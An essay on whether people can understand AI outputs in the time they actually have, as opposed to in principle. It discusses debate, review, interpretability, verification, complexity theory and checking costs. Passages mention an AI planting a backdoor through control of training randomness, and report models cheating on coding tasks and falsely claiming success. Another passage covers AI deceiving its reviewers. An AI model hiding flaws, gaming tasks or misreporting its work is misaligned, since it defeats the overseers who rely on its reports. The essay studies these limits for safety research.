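# In principle or in the time available: what AI safety arguments assume about human understanding

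## What is the difference between understandable in principle and understandable in time?

AI safety is research that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because someone misuses a system, the system makes a mistake, or it pursues an aim its developers never intended. An argument that a particular system is safe to use usually depends on a person understanding an answer, a piece of code or the system's internal workings well enough to notice a problem.

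Four approaches depend on human understanding in different ways. In human review, a person reads what an AI system has produced and decides whether to accept it. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, in the hope that choosing between arguments is easier than finding the answer unaided. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out what it computes and how. Formal verification uses a machine to check a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do, but people still have to understand the specification.

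The claim that people can understand something has two meanings. A thing is *understandable in principle* if some person could understand it given unlimited time, patience and paper. It is *understandable within a budget* if named people, with stated training and help, can understand it in a stated time with a stated error rate. Their time budget is the person-hours and calendar time they have for the job.

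The definitions differ in their quantifiers, the parts of a sentence that mean "there is some" or "for every". Write U(p, X, t) for "person p understands X after t hours". Then:

- X is understandable in principle if there is some person p and some number t such that U(p, X, t).
- X is understandable within a budget if U(p, X, T) holds for these people p and this number T.

Under the in-principle definition, t can be arbitrarily large and nobody has to name it, whereas under the budget definition somebody fixes T before the work begins. The definitions differ more when the claim covers everything a system might produce. Each output may be understandable in some amount of time without any single amount being enough for all of them, because longer outputs take longer to understand.

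The two claims also need different evidence. If a reviewer gives up on a program after a month, her failure counts against the claim that she can understand it in a month. It does not refute the claim that she could understand it eventually, and neither would a failure after ten years. Researchers can test a claim about understanding within a time limit by giving the people it specifies that amount of time and counting their mistakes. The definition needs to include an error rate because anyone can finish on time by reading carelessly.

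In-principle standards are still useful as targets. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided, a problem most researchers call scalable oversight. The goal is a training signal as good as one from a human overseer who understood all the system's reasons and "had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision". No such overseer exists, but the plan is to approach that standard by having AI systems point out flaws in one another's work. How close real overseers come to it in the time they have is a separate question.

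### Ten million lines

Suppose a program has ten million lines, none of them hard to understand, and a competent engineer needs ten seconds to read each one. Reading the program once would take about 27,800 hours, or about 14 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

Fourteen engineers could divide the program among themselves and finish in a year, a fourteenth of the time one engineer would need, with the same total person-hours. About 170 could finish in a month. If reading were the only work involved, a company with enough money could hire enough engineers to meet almost any deadline.

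But none of the fourteen engineers has read the whole program. Each has read about 700,000 lines, or seven percent of it. The chance that the same engineer has read both of two randomly chosen lines is one in fourteen. Dividing the program sensibly would improve on this, since related lines tend to sit together, but some of the worst faults lie between parts that look unrelated. For example, two modules might each be written on the assumption that the other checks the user's password. An engineer who reads only one of them sees nothing wrong. To find the fault, the two engineers have to compare notes on the password check, and they do not know in advance that this is what they need to discuss.

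The hours of reading are therefore only a lower limit on the time needed. Ten million lines contain about 50 trillion pairs of lines, and spending ten seconds on each pair would take roughly 70 million working years. Nobody would work that way, because the lines in most pairs are unrelated. Engineers instead rely on summaries, diagrams, tests and meetings, which take hours that the first estimate left out and can miss the detail that mattered. By year fourteen, the single reader would also have forgotten much of what she read in year one, and her colleagues would have rewritten the program.

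### Four things that go by the name of understanding

A real case of about this size came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had worked with the AI model Claude to find it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. At ten seconds a line, reading it once would take a person nearly 24 working years.

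Certifying the proof took a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people then compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. The people involved understood the statement and the method of checking, but did not need to understand the proof's 17 million lines.

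So it matters which kind of understanding a safety argument requires. One kind is seeing that each line is correct, given the lines before it. The engineers do this with their ten million lines, and for the Riemann proof the checkers did it instead.

Another is knowing that a result is correct. Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is correct, and there are other such cases. On 24 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a machine-checked proof that VP≠VNP, which means roughly that some polynomials cannot be calculated efficiently. Two days later, 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that no mathematician had yet gone through all of Anthropic's proof by hand.

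Knowing why a result is correct is different again. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), says that no human being can now reasonably claim even to understand the document. It also denies that any mathematician can be fully certain the proof is correct, but this complaint is much weaker, given how many independent checkers agree. A version in ordinary mathematical prose would not help soon. Its true length is about 60,000 pages, which would take three working years to read at ten pages an hour, a generous pace for dense mathematics. Alpöge first put the length at over 250,000 pages but then called that figure a joke, as Landymore (2026) relates in *Human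 Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would not call something a "proof" if it gives people no insight. Mathematicians can reasonably want that. For safety, how someone intends to use the result matters more than what it is called. An engineer can rely on the checked proof today if they only need the theorem to be true, but they cannot yet adapt the proof's method to a new problem.

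The last kind of understanding is the ability to predict what a system will do next, which does not always accompany the other kinds. A clerk who has used the same payroll program for years may predict its behaviour well without having seen its code, while a programmer who can follow every line of another program may still have no quicker way to find out what it does with a new input than to run it. Safety arguments often need prediction most of all, because a system in use will meet situations that nobody tested. Of the safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe) that Shah and colleagues discuss, the most demanding would require analysing a model well enough to certify its outputs as safe without checking every possible input. In 2025 they judged the field to be far from any such case, though they thought advances in interpretability could in principle allow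 one.

### The step that people leave out

We can write the shift from "could in principle" to "will in time" as a short argument. Let X be whatever people need to understand, whether a program, a debate, a network or a proof.

1. A person could understand each part of X.
2. So, given enough time, a person could understand X.
3. Skilled people will examine X before anyone relies on it.
4. *Missing premise:* understanding X, in the sense that safety requires, costs no more than the person-hours and calendar time those people have.
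5. So those people will understand X before anyone relies on it.

The conclusion does not follow without the premise about how long understanding takes. Everything else on the list can be true of the ten-million-line program even if its reviewers have only two weeks, which is too short to understand it. The step from the parts to the whole is also open to doubt, partly because philosophers disagree about how much "in principle" allows. The meaning of "understand" can also change, from following each part at the top of the list to predicting the behaviour of the whole at the bottom.

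People usually leave the premise out because it used to be true and they had no reason to state it, not because they were careless. Osmani (2026) gives an example from software in *Agentic Code Review*. He argues that review worked because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. No one designed the process around that fact. Now an AI agent can write a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before.

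Reviewers seem to notice the difference between what they could understand in principle and what they have time to understand. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The exact figures deserve little weight, because a company that sells AI code review paid for the survey and confidence is a poor measure of understanding. However, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also found that developers skimmed what their software agents had done. They took the agent's plan as a guide to its actual work and passing tests as a sign of correct code. Skilled people did examine the work, as the argument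 requires, but they did not fully understand it. The study explains this as a sensible adaptation to the limits they worked under.

*AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, predicts that humans will eventually read, understand and, if necessary, fix the new AI-generated proofs. It adds that "this will take time" but doesn't estimate how much. That may be good enough for mathematics, since readers can take ten years to get to a theorem, but a company that plans to release a system next month needs to know how long understanding it will take.

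### Polynomial time, PSPACE and oracles

Computer scientists encountered the same ambiguity and developed a theory to address it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, logicians in the 1930s asked which problems a mechanical method could decide in principle, with no limit on the number of steps. Complexity theory, which developed in the 1960s, studies how many steps the method needs. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) defends the philosophical importance of that question by comparing two finite tasks, reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

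His best illustration comes from a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956, about deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always settle this by trying every string of that length, about 2ⁿ of them if each symbol is a 0 or a 1. But for n = 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search is over.

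A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. For an input of length 100, n² is 10,000 steps. An exponential method taking 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. Theorists call polynomial-time methods efficient, and they are surprisingly often efficient in practice.

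A polynomial-time method can still take longer than a person has, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a method taking n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial, and *Strict Finitism's Unrequited Love for Computational Complexity* (Arteche, 2021) disputes the common belief that complexity theory is about what is feasible in practice at all. Even reading the ten-million-line program once took 14 years, although reading time is proportional to the program's length, which is about as efficient as a method that reads its whole input can be.

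*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Limited memory can support a very long computation because the computer can erase it and use it again. To find out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves, a machine can play out one line of moves to the end, note the result, clear the board and try the next. It needs memory for little more than one board and a list of moves, but it may have to play an exponential number of games. PSPACE matters to AI safety because of a theorem about debate. According to the summary in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a judge who works only in polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE by listening to two debaters of unlimited ability. The paper adds that earlier work had shown what debate could solve in principle but had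 not analysed how much human oversight it would require.

An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers any question of a certain kind in a single step. Theorists use oracles to study what else a machine could do with those answers. Some work on debate treats human judgment as an oracle. The procedure asks a person a question, receives an answer and counts one human query, however long the person took. Twenty queries take a little over three minutes if each takes ten seconds, but three working years if each takes 300 hours.

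## Would unlimited time let people understand everything an AI does?

One step in the argument above was that a person could understand X given enough time. Some thinkers believe this is true of anything that has an explanation, while others expect advanced AI to be an exception. Most arguments for an exception show only that understanding would take a very long time, and a person with unlimited time could finish any task that takes a finite amount of it.

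### Universal explainers and closed minds

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that has an explanation. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The LessWrong post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something that no machine could supply, Deutsch thinks Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he likens to believing in the supernatural.

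Deutsch draws on the theory of computation. A computer is universal if, with enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run. A cheap laptop is universal, so a supercomputer is faster but can't compute anything that the laptop couldn't with enough time and memory. Deutsch believes that human minds are universal too.

A reader commenting on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal. People have finite memories, so some theories may not fit, and a limit on how much people can remember becomes a limit on what they can understand. This is a good objection to claims about the unaided brain, but it is weaker here because the in-principle definition allows unlimited paper. Still, paper may not help with an idea that someone has to hold in mind all at once.

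Dwarkesh Patel raised another difficulty when he interviewed Deutsch on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Between 21 and 24 percent of Americans in a national literacy survey scored at the lowest level, where people cannot reliably total a bank deposit slip, which raises the question of whether they could explain quantum computing. A defender of Deutsch might blame schooling or lack of interest. In any case, these adults are not a counterexample, because the in-principle claim requires only one person who could explain it.

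The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to something if it could never form the concepts needed to understand it. A monkey is closed to much of what we understand, and more time would not help, because it cannot form the concepts. McGinn thinks people are closed to the link between brain and consciousness, though he does not regard the link itself as magical. We can observe experiences only by introspection and neurons only by examining brains, so neither method leads us to what connects them.

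Unlimited time would not help if people were closed to some of an AI's reasoning, meaning that it used concepts no human could form. This is possible, but nobody has given much reason to expect it. McGinn's argument for closure rests on peculiarities of consciousness that an AI system's computations do not share. Engineers with access to the system can read every number in it and trace every operation. To extend the argument to AI, someone would have to show that the system uses such a concept, and it is hard to see how any human could describe it. Deutsch has not ruled closure out, because he assumes, without arguing for it, that understanding is a kind of computation.

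Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more limited claim than Deutsch, that people could in principle understand intelligence. They argue for it in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill us all. Scientists who declared something beyond understanding have usually been wrong. Lord Kelvin, for example, was still defending a special "vital principle" in living things in 1903. Intelligence also has regularities that a theory could capture, since the brains that evolved to chip handaxes went on to invent nuclear reactors. People already fully understand some narrow systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which its programmers wrote by hand.

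They do not infer that anyone will understand ChatGPT. A large language model might produce one behaviour through machinery in a thousand different places, in which case it may have no description that is both complete and short. They compare this to fire, which scientists understand very well without being able to predict which ember will float west. They also do not infer that AI is safe to build. A superintelligence could kill us even if someone could eventually have understood it, and they consider humanity "nowhere near close" to a mature science of intelligence. They think the in-principle claim matters mainly for what to do once the race to build superintelligence has stopped and researchers have time. A company about to release a system would also need to know about that system's specific behaviours.

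### Yampolskiy's impossibility results

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that some decisions of a superintelligent AI "will never be explainable, even in principle". His first claim, *unexplainability*, is that for certain decisions no explanation is both fully accurate and comprehensible. His second, *incomprehensibility*, is that for certain decisions no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. He gives several arguments for these claims, and they vary widely in strength.

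Suppose a neural network uses a hundred facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a loan. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. An explanation that includes all hundred facts and all the network's weights is accurate, but it is just a copy of the network. The lender has to choose between a short explanation and an accurate one, whereas someone with unlimited time could read the accurate one in full.

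Yampolskiy then uses a theorem about data compression to show that the long version is sometimes unavoidable. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, even counting the empty one, so no method can give every string of length N a shorter code of its own. If we write decisions as strings, some have no complete description shorter than themselves. This limit is absolute, but it only restricts how short an explanation can be. It also leaves open whether an AI's actual decisions are among the incompressible ones.

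Yampolskiy also argues from differences in intelligence. Adults give five-year-olds simplified or false accounts of where babies come from, and he expects the gap between superintelligence and adults to be at least as wide. He predicts that people will be unable to grasp any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ score ranks people against one another on a test, usually a timed one, and does not measure the difficulty of ideas. To show that the gap sets an absolute limit, Yampolskiy would need something like McGinn's closure. The comparison with children does not establish it, because the five-year-old will understand DNA in ten years or so.

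Yampolskiy also appeals to a hierarchy of abstract machines. A machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot check whether brackets balance in strings of arbitrary length, because the count it must keep has no limit. A machine with unlimited memory can do it easily. Yampolskiy says that people will similarly fail to comprehend some of a superintelligence's explanations because they are not in the same class of machine, "even if theoretically, given infinite time, they are". With that last clause he concedes, at least for this argument, that people could understand the explanations in principle. Elsewhere he quotes Muggleton and colleagues, who suggest measuring incomprehension by how long people spend inspecting a program, which also treats incomprehension as a matter of time.

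Yampolskiy's strongest argument relies on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements without a proof. Yampolskiy matches decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He admits that the matching need not preserve meaning. A bigger problem is that the theorem leaves no actual AI decision without a proof. An AI reaches each decision in a finite number of steps, and a record of those steps proves that this program, given this input, produces this output.

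The theorem and related results do apply to some claims about everything a program might ever do, such as "this program will never reveal the password". No method, however long it runs, can settle every such claim for every program. But this limit applies to AI systems as much as to people, and people can still prove such claims about particular programs. Any real computer also has finite memory, so an exhaustive search through its possible states would settle the matter, if only in principle.

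Aaronson makes a related point about people who say that no computer could ever pass for a human in conversation. Any realistic conversation is finite, so a computer could pass by using a finite table that lists every possible conversation history with a good reply to each, though the table would not fit in the observable universe. Aaronson concludes that these critics must either concede that a computer might pass and deny that passing is enough, or argue that passing would take astronomical resources. People who say humans could never understand everything an AI does have a similar choice. They can argue that some things are closed to the human mind, as McGinn does about consciousness, or that understanding would take too much time or other resources. Yampolskiy's better arguments are of the second kind.

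### Human-sized steps at polynomial extra cost

The most exact argument for the in-principle claim comes from Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. They were answering a worry that some AI computations might not break down into steps that a human could judge. Their reply runs roughly as follows:

1. According to the *extended Church–Turing thesis*, a Turing machine (a very simple idealised computer) can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown.
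2. What an AI does is a computation.
3. Human judgement is also a computation.
4. So a version of the AI's computation in human-sized steps exists, and it is at most polynomially longer.

The thesis is a conjecture about the physical world, and quantum computers probably violate it, since they can factor large numbers much faster than any known method for ordinary computers. That hardly matters for AI systems running on ordinary chips. McGinn would object to the third premise, but the argument needs only the weaker premise that people can check a single step of a Turing machine. Nearly anyone can do that, since each step consists of reading a symbol, looking up a rule, writing a symbol and moving one place along.

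Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that this may be of little use, because the human version could be longer by a polynomial such as n¹⁰⁰. Nobody could then write it out, even when the AI's own version is short. The table below shows how long the human version would take under different polynomials for an AI computation of 1,000 steps, if a person needs ten seconds for each human-sized step and works 2,000 hours a year.

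| Human steps for n AI steps | Human steps when n = 1,000 | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 | under 3 hours |
| n¹·⁵ | about 32,000 | 88 hours |
| n² | 1 million | 1.4 working years |
| n³ | 1 billion | 1,400 working years |
| n¹⁰⁰ | 10³⁰⁰ | about 10²⁹⁴ working years |

Every row is consistent with the extended Church–Turing thesis. A supervisor who knows only that the extra time is polynomial cannot tell whether the job will take an afternoon or billions of years.

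Brown-Cohen and Irving also describe how the gap could arise. The human-sized argument for an answer might be about as long as all the text a model trained on, while the model has learned shortcuts that reach the answer in the hundredth root of that number of steps. The hundredth root is an exaggeration, since an argument of ten trillion steps would shrink to about 1.35. But even with a square root, the model would need only about three million steps, while a person checking all ten trillion human-sized ones would need 14 million working years. Similarly, a doctor may recognise a rash at a glance because she has seen thousands of patients, but to justify the diagnosis in full she would have to go back through those cases.

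This matters for debate because Brown-Cohen and Irving accept that their protocols are no use when the human-sized version is too long to produce. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), those protocols require the debaters to write that version out in full.

### Checking every step and still not understanding

Philosophers of science had already met this problem in computer simulations. Paul Humphreys gave the standard definitions in 2009, and San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* presents both. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if they do not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all those elements. In the notation of the previous section, a process X is opaque to p until p has spent enough hours on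 it, and essentially opaque if no number t makes U(p, X, t) true.

Humphreys held that simulations are essentially opaque to humans because their computations are so fast and complex that nobody can "in practice reproduce or understand" them. But his definition of essential opacity requires that understanding be impossible, and difficulty in practice does not establish that. He goes from "people will not manage it in the time they have" to "people could not manage it at all". One could defend him by counting a lifespan of about eighty years as part of human nature. Anything that takes a century to check would then be essentially opaque to each of us, but "essentially" would only mean that we could not understand it within a lifetime.

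San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees and that scientists can reduce it. His example is a swinging pendulum of length L, whose angle θ obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where g is the strength of gravity. The equation has no solution in elementary functions, so a scientist would normally have a computer work through the motion in many small steps. For small swings, though, sin θ is very nearly θ. Someone who knows this can replace one with the other and get a solution that fits on a line: θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t), where θ₀ is the starting angle. All the opacity has gone, at the price of a restriction to small swings. At ten degrees the approximation is off by half a percent, and at ninety degrees by 57 percent. Expert knowledge can therefore make understanding far cheaper without any extra hours of checking, provided that the system stays within the range where the shortcut works.

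San Pedro concedes that the expert's knowledge may be opaque to everyone else. In that case, the shortcut has moved the opacity to the expert's knowledge, and the people who rely on the shortcut have to trust the expert.

Humphreys attributed opacity to the number of computational steps. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that this is only one source of opacity. He imagines a "super-scientist" called Susan who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. Susan may know that a variable rose above 1 at some step, and that it was above 0.8 just before, without seeing that the second fact helps to explain the first. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong. Beisbart concludes that she lacks understanding, because understanding requires grasping connections and being able to reason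 about slightly different cases. He defines a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

Susan's case exposes a gap in the argument from the extended Church–Turing thesis. A complete set of human-sized steps would at best put us all in Susan's position, with a correct record and no idea why it came out as it did. She could instead use her unlimited time to rerun the simulation, changing one thing after another, and Beisbart agrees that scientists learn a lot this way. His main example is a climate model that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. One processor needed about four hours to simulate a month with a low-resolution version of the model. At that rate, one run to test how different assumptions about clouds would change the prediction takes 220 days. Beisbart thinks that even after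 many such runs, scientists can often predict only the direction of a change, not its size.

Beisbart treats all this as difficulty, and he avoids defining opacity as impossibility because then nobody could ever overcome it. So Susan's case is not a counterexample to the in-principle claim, but it adds another difficulty to those that reading time leaves out.

### How much can a person do in practice?

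Philosophers of mathematics argued about the words "in principle" decades before Humphreys. Constructivists connect the truth of a mathematical statement with our ability to prove it, and most mean an ability in principle. They accept that there is an answer to whether a trillion-digit number is prime, because someone could in principle try every possible divisor. Strict finitists reply that nobody could do this, and that only what people can do in practice should count.

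In "Wang's Paradox" (1975), Michael Dummett concluded that the strict finitists' position was incoherent. If someone can take in a proof of n steps, surely they can take in one of n + 1. Repeating this reasoning from a proof of one step implies that people can take in proofs of any length, which strict finitists deny. Dummett compared such cases to the heartbeats of a childhood, which ends even though no single heartbeat turns a child into an adult.

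A stated error rate largely solves this problem for budgets. Suppose a reader judges each step correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others. She gets all n steps right with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90 percent for 100 steps, 37 percent for 1,000 and one in 22,000 for 10,000. No single extra step makes much difference, as Dummett said. But if we require at least a 90 percent chance of no mistakes, 105 steps are acceptable and 106 are not. The 90 percent threshold is our choice, but once we have made it, "if she can manage n steps, she can manage n + 1" is false at n = 105, so the paradox does not arise.

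Aaronson argues that our ordinary idea of knowledge also depends on how much computation an answer takes. In 2011 the largest known prime number was p = 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has nearly 13 million digits. Let p′ be the next prime after p. We can be certain that exactly one such number exists, and we could write a program guaranteed to find it within a number of steps we can calculate beforehand. But nobody would say p′ was a known prime. The best reason Aaronson can find is that we have a fast method for writing out the digits of p, but no comparably fast method that provably finds p′.

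Aaronson takes a smaller example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591, although both tasks concern the same fact. Aaronson suggests that knowing often means having a method for answering a range of questions, and he would add "in a reasonable amount of time".

He grants that complexity theory has little to offer when we only want to know whether one fact determines another. A network's weights, its input and any random numbers it draws together determine its output, so in that sense an engineer with a copy of the weights already has everything she needs to work out what the system will do. But like mathematicians with p′, she has only an exact description and a procedure that is sure to finish, and she may not know the answer by the time she has to decide whether to switch the system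 on.

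## Is checking an AI's work cheap enough for people to do it?

An engineer who cannot predict what an AI system will do could let it do the work and then check the result. Most plans for human oversight assume that checking the work takes much less effort than doing it. Jan Leike led research at OpenAI on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he gave five reasons for his optimism, including that "evaluation is easier than generation".

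Checking work can be easier than doing it and still take a lot of effort. If checking takes 1% as long as doing the work, 1,000 hours of work need ten hours of checking, which most companies could manage. But if an AI system does 1,000 hours' worth of work every hour, the same ratio becomes a problem, because the company needs ten people checking around the clock, or about 44 full-time staff.

### Sudoku and the class NP

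Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as an example of a task that is much easier to check than to do. A puzzle with 30 digits filled in has 51 blanks, and there are nearly 5 × 10⁴⁸ ways to fill them. To check a finished grid, a person only has to look at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

Sudoku belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check any proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some of these problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. Leike cites this as the formal version of his principle.

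John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that the problem class NP is a poor guide to whether checking is easier than doing in other kinds of work. A problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so people who learned the principle from NP learned it from problems that theorists had selected for being easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it stops.

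One reply is that a customer can refuse any program unless it is obvious that it will stop, and ask for a simpler one instead. That works if the customer can do without the good programs this rule rejects along with the bad ones, and if programs that look simple really are simple.

NP is also asymmetric in a way that matters for safety. Someone who has found an input that makes a program reveal the password can prove in seconds that it exists by typing it in. Someone who claims that no such input exists may be able to prove it, but the proof could be very long. Safety reviewers usually want to establish the second kind of claim. Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write and which anyone can quickly see is working. But a visitor would not discover that two of its modules each rely on the other to check passwords.

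### Twelve hours of review for 1,000 hours of research

Leike's best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviewers spend about three hours each, or 12 hours in total. When the organisers had two committees judge the same papers, the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time. Leike finds this impressive because writing a paper takes around a hundred times as long as reviewing it.

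The committees' agreement is less impressive when compared with chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right, because reviewers with the same training can miss the same mistake. Leike acknowledges that academic review is noisy and limits his claim to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. Still, he is one of the few people in this dispute to say how many hours checking takes, so his claim is about what people can check in limited time.

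Leike also says his argument might fail when someone is trying to hide a flaw from reviewers, because such work may be much harder to check. Most NeurIPS authors are not trying to do this. For example, an AI system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. Reviewers who suspect that code is dangerous also cannot run it to see what happens. Leike thinks rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw in such a case.

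This can be a problem even if the AI is not malicious. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that when developers train a system on human approval, the mistakes that remain are the ones people tend not to notice. It also cites developers' tests of models released in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Reviewers can still catch most such errors fairly easily, but the 12 hours that are enough to review an honest author's paper may not be enough for a paper from a system like this.

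Leike proposes discarding whatever people cannot rigorously evaluate. If a model writes code that relies on a number being prime and can't give evidence that it is, reviewers reject the code, even though the model may be right. This policy is sensible, and it narrows a claim about all of an AI's work to one about the part that reviewers have time to check. But reviewers will also reject some good work, which a less careful competitor might use.

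By January 2026, Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he writes that people can still read and understand what models produce. He expects this to remain true of an automated researcher at human level, because alignment research is "our domain of expertise after all". But expertise only shows that his team could understand the work if they took the time. He reports that Claude already writes almost all of the research code and does most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what models did in tests. He doesn't say how much of this his team checks. He also reports little progress on overseeing hard tasks that have no clear standard of success, despite much of a year's effort.

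### Not knowing what to look for

Wentworth's second objection, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), is about expertise. He looks around his house at his keyboard, chair, refrigerator and water bottle, and believes that if he researched any one of them in depth, he would usually find an avoidable flaw that he had overlooked and would have paid to fix. In a comment, he gives the example of a desk and screen that put his neck at a slightly awkward angle. He adjusts without noticing, and hours later his neck hurts. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice, and he expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to be in the buyers' position.

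Wentworth disputes the claim that checking is easy enough to rely on. Several readers replied that testing a chair by sitting in it is still far easier than building one. This is true, but it supports only the weaker claim that checking is easier than doing. Wentworth adds that even one property can cause trouble if people need it to survive and can't easily verify it.

Wentworth's household examples concern limited time, since he says an in-depth investigation would reveal the faults. One commenter asked how much he would have to spend on evaluating an object before he found a significant improvement, and said everyone would agree that such an amount exists. The dispute lacks an estimate of that amount. Wentworth agreed that his view is testable but said the tests would take a great deal of work, because they require deep research into many different things.

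Another of his examples may not depend on how much time he has. He wants to know which refrigerator is best by his own long-term values, and an AI gives him a proof that a certain model is best. He says he could not verify the proof, because he does not understand his values well enough to tell whether it makes the right assumptions about them. Spending more time on the proof would not help, though reflecting more on his values might.

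### Yudkowsky's claim and Christiano's reply

Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim in "AGI Ruin" (2022), which MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, hosts on its website. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky thinks that the first people to build it safely will have to use it for a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building an AGI that kills everyone. He then argues that people could not check the plan for such an act:

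1. People do not know how to carry out a pivotal act now.
2. An AGI that can plan one must therefore know things about the world that people do not.
3. So people cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything that the plan would do.
4. So no plan for a pivotal act is one that people can check and then safely carry out.

The third step does not always follow from the second. No mathematician knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, but once Alpöge and Claude had a proof in Lean, people used proof-checking software to certify it in a day. A better version of Yudkowsky's argument relies on another item in his list, that an AGI's outputs pass through a huge and partly unknown world before they have their effects. A plan to build new machinery could fail because of a fact about chemistry that only the AGI knows, whereas a proof is correct whatever happens in the world.

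The third step also sets a very high standard, since regulators approve new vaccines on good evidence that they are safe enough, though nobody understands *all* of their effects. Yudkowsky himself says he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He would probably answer that vaccines don't try to deceive regulators. He compares checking the plans of an AI as smart as yourself to checking those of an untrustworthy person who is trying to fool you, in which case an effect you overlook may be the important one.

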